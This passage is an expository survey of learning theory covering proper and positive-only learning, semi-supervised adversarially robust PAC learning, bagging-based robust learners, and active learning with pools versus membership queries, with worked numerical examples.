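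A proper learner that has seen only blanks must return one of these rules, so it has to name a finite set that contains most of the probability. If the inputs are whole numbers, it can name all the numbers up to the largest in its sample. This method fails for real numbers because infinitely many lie below any given one. Shai Ben-David and colleagues showed in 2019 that the finite-set problem is solvable exactly when the number of possible inputs is below ℵ_ω, the smallest infinite size larger than all of ℵ₀ (the size of the set of whole numbers), ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. ZFC does not settle whether the set of real numbers is smaller than ℵ_ω.

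A learner that knows the marginal avoids this difficulty because it can identify a finite set with nearly all the probability. An improper learner avoids it by predicting "blank" everywhere. Adding that rule to the class would make the class properly learnable, even though the larger class produces the same labellings of every finite set of inputs. Therefore, no measure that depends only on how a class labels finite sets, such as the VC dimension, can determine which classes have proper learners.

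Similar problems arise with two labels if the learner sees only positive examples. Medical records, for instance, may list confirmed cases of a disease without certifying that anyone is free of it. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in this setting, some classes have improper learners but no proper ones, and others have proper learners only if randomness is allowed. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) gives a class of VC dimension 2 for which ZFC does not determine whether a deterministic proper learner exists.

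The construction uses a huge set A and an endless list of extra inputs, called markers. Each rule labels as positive either all of A plus one marker, or just a single input. A learner that sees two different positive examples from A knows that all of A is positive, but no rule labels only A positive, so the learner must also include a marker, which may be a common negative input. A randomised learner limits this risk by choosing the marker at random from a long list.

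Unlabelled points could replace the random choice. With 200 of them, a learner can add whichever of the first 100 markers appears least often. With 95% confidence, that marker makes up at most 5% of inputs.

### Resisting altered inputs

A rule may classify a scan correctly but fail when someone rotates it by a few degrees or changes a few pixels. In adversarially robust learning, each input x has a set U(x) of permitted alterations, including x itself. A rule makes a robust error on x if it gives the wrong label to any member of U(x). The learner knows U but not which inputs will occur.

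Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, show that the number of labels and the total amount of data depend on different properties of the class:

- The dimension VC_U is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every labelling robustly, giving all alterations of each input the same label.
- The robust shattering dimension RS_U uses pairs of inputs that share an alteration. It is the largest number of pairs for which the class can make an independent choice in each pair: label 1 for all alterations of the first input, or label 0 for all alterations of the second.

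VC_U is at most RS_U, which is at most the ordinary VC dimension. Any supervised learner needs at least on the order of RS_U/ε labels, even if some rule in the class makes no robust errors.

The two dimensions can differ greatly. Attias and colleagues use an example from a 2019 paper by Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro. (Their printed formula swaps two labels, which would make the problem trivial.) Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of scans, and the two scans in each pair share one altered image. Every rule gives label 1 to all other versions of the first scan and label 0 to all other versions of the second. The rules differ only in how they label the 1,000 shared images, and every combination of those labels is possible.

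If the target makes no robust errors, only one scan from each pair can occur, the one whose label matches the shared image's label. The learner already knows every scan's label, so labels add no information. It has to find out which scan in each pair occurs. RS_U is 1,000, but VC_U is 0 because no rule labels all versions of a first scan 0 or all versions of a second scan 1.

If the 1,000 scans that occur are equally common, 100 labelled examples cover about 95 pairs. The learner has to guess on the other pairs, so its robust error is about 45%. With 2,300 examples, which can all be unlabelled, the error falls to about 5%.

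### Learning labels first and robustness second

The method of Attias and colleagues separates the two kinds of information:

1. Mark each rule as undefined on every input x where it gives different labels to members of U(x). An undefined value counts as a mistake. This turns the class into one whose VC dimension is VC_U.
2. Use the labelled examples to learn a rule h₁ with an ordinary error of at most ε/3. This rule may still fail on altered inputs.
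3. Label the unlabelled points with h₁.
4. Run a supervised robust learner on these points, and return its rule h₂.

The target has zero robust error on the true labels, so its robust error on the labels from h₁ is at most ε/3. The last step outputs h₂, whose robust error on those same labels is at most ε/3 higher, or 2ε/3 in total. Switching back to the true labels adds at most another ε/3, so h₂ has a robust error of at most ε.

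Up to logarithmic factors, the method needs (VC_U + log(1/δ))/ε labelled examples. It also needs as many unlabelled points as the robust learner in the last step would need labelled examples. The total amount of data therefore does not fall, but most of it no longer needs labels. A matching lower bound shows that a learner that does not know the marginal needs at least on the order of RS_U/ε examples in total.

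The saving in labels comes with a weaker guarantee when no rule in the class is perfect. If the best rule has a robust error of η, the method guarantees an error of at most 3η + ε, which is 6% plus ε when η = 2%. To guarantee η + ε, a learner needs on the order of RS_U/ε² labels, even if it knows the marginal distribution. For some classes, a learner with only on the order of VC_U labels cannot guarantee an error much below 1.5η.

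### What later work changes

In 2022, the best known method for supervised robust learning could need exponentially many labels in the VC dimension d. Attias and colleagues could therefore claim that even a simpler version of their method, which used d in place of VC_U, needed exponentially fewer labels. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) have since removed that part of the advantage. They independently proved that on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε labels are enough for supervised learners, whatever alterations are permitted.

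Both use bagging, which trains many rules on random parts of the sample and combines their predictions by vote. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, each part includes any given example with probability 1/2, and each rule makes as few robust errors as possible on its part. The vote is essential because, for some classes of VC dimension 1, no proper learner succeeds.

The error bound comes from leaving out each of m examples in turn and counting how often the vote of rules trained on the others fails on some alteration of the omitted example. A rule is right on every alteration of the examples it was trained on, so a mistake on an alteration shows that the original example was missing from that rule's part of the sample. A class of VC dimension d can produce too few patterns of mistakes to show this for many examples at once, so the vote fails on at most 60d of the m examples.

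The arbitrarily large gap remains, because the lower bound of RS_U/ε still applies to every supervised learner. In the example with pairs of scans, the VC dimension is also 1,000, so bagging cannot replace the missing information about which scans occur. It does reduce the number of unlabelled points the semi-supervised method needs. If Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner carries out the last step, on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε unlabelled points are enough, whereas the earlier variant in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* needed a number that also grew with the number of measurements per input.

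### Choosing which points to label

An active learner sees unlabelled points first, then decides, one at a time, which labels to request. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives thresholds as the standard example of the advantage of active learning. A supervised learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels to learn a threshold, whereas an active learner using binary search needs about log₂(1/ε).

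Suppose a hospital has measured the protein levels of 300 patients and can test any of them for the disease. It tests the patient in the middle of the ranking. If that patient is ill, so is everyone with a lower level, and the search continues in the upper half. If not, it continues in the lower half. There are 301 possible cutoffs between the patients, so nine tests reveal all 300 labels. The hospital then has exactly what a supervised learner would get from 300 tests. For an error of at most 1% at 95% confidence, the numbers of labels compare as follows under a smooth marginal:

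| Learner | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Simple supervised rule | 300 |
| Midpoint rule with a known marginal | 148 to 185 |
| Binary search in a pool of 300 unlabelled points | 9 |
| Binary search on the percentiles of a known marginal | 6 |

Halving ε roughly doubles the first two numbers but adds only about one label to the others. The unlabelled points still have to cover the range of inputs densely enough, but the learner can infer most of their labels from a few well-chosen answers.

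### When a pool can replace freely chosen questions

Binary search works in a pool because some patient always lies near the middle of the remaining range. When each patient has several measurements, the most informative point to label may be a combination of values that no real patient has. A membership query lets the learner request the label of any point, including an invented one.

Suppose the inputs form 100 small clusters along a parabola. The target either labels every cluster 1 or is a line that cuts off a single cluster and labels it 0. Labelling a point in the pool can rule out only one of these lines. But the lines have different slopes, and the label of a point far from the data can show whether the line is steeper than a chosen slope, so the learner can do a binary search over the lines.

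Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, uses this idea to construct a distribution on which a pool learner needs at least 50 labels to reach an error of 0.25% with probability 3/4, even if it knows the distribution. A learner that can make membership queries can identify the target exactly with eight of them.

Sharma then identifies conditions under which a pool is as good as free choice. Consider linear boundaries through the origin in n dimensions, where only the direction of an input affects its label. Two conditions on the marginal suffice:

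- No flat boundary through the origin has positive probability.
- Every open range of directions, taken together with the opposite directions, has positive probability.

When both conditions hold, a pool learner needs on the order of n log³ n × log(n/(εδ)) labels, and the same bound holds for all such marginals. The general lower bound is of order n log(1/ε). If either condition fails, a pool learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels for some marginals, while a learner with membership queries needs only on the order of log(1/ε).

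The learner simulates an existing membership-query algorithm. It first uses unlabelled points to find a margin so narrow that few inputs can lie that close to any boundary. It then draws a sample large enough for ordinary learning and runs the algorithm to label every point in the sample. Whenever the algorithm queries an invented point, the learner waits for a real point in nearly the same or nearly the opposite direction and requests its label, reversing the label if the direction is opposite. These answers may be wrong close to the boundary, so Sharma modified the algorithm to tolerate these errors.

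The learner can thus query only the unlabelled points it has drawn, and it may have to draw a very large number to find useful ones. Even when directions are uniformly distributed, this method's unlabelled sample grows exponentially with n. In three or more dimensions, whatever number of unlabelled points is fixed in advance, some marginal that meets the conditions still requires at least 1/(10ε) labels, or 100 for an error of 0.1%. If the limit is a million points, for example, the useful directions may turn up only once in 100 million draws.

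For more regular marginals, a limit on the number of unlabelled points can work even if it is fixed in advance. If the marginal is log-concave, as a Gaussian is, and the boundary passes through its mean, a fixed number of unlabelled points keeps the number of labels polylogarithmic in 1/ε. If the boundary may lie anywhere, few labels are still enough under a Gaussian, but Sharma cites a 2024 result by Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues that a learner with so few labels may have to inspect a number of unlabelled points exponential in 1/ε.
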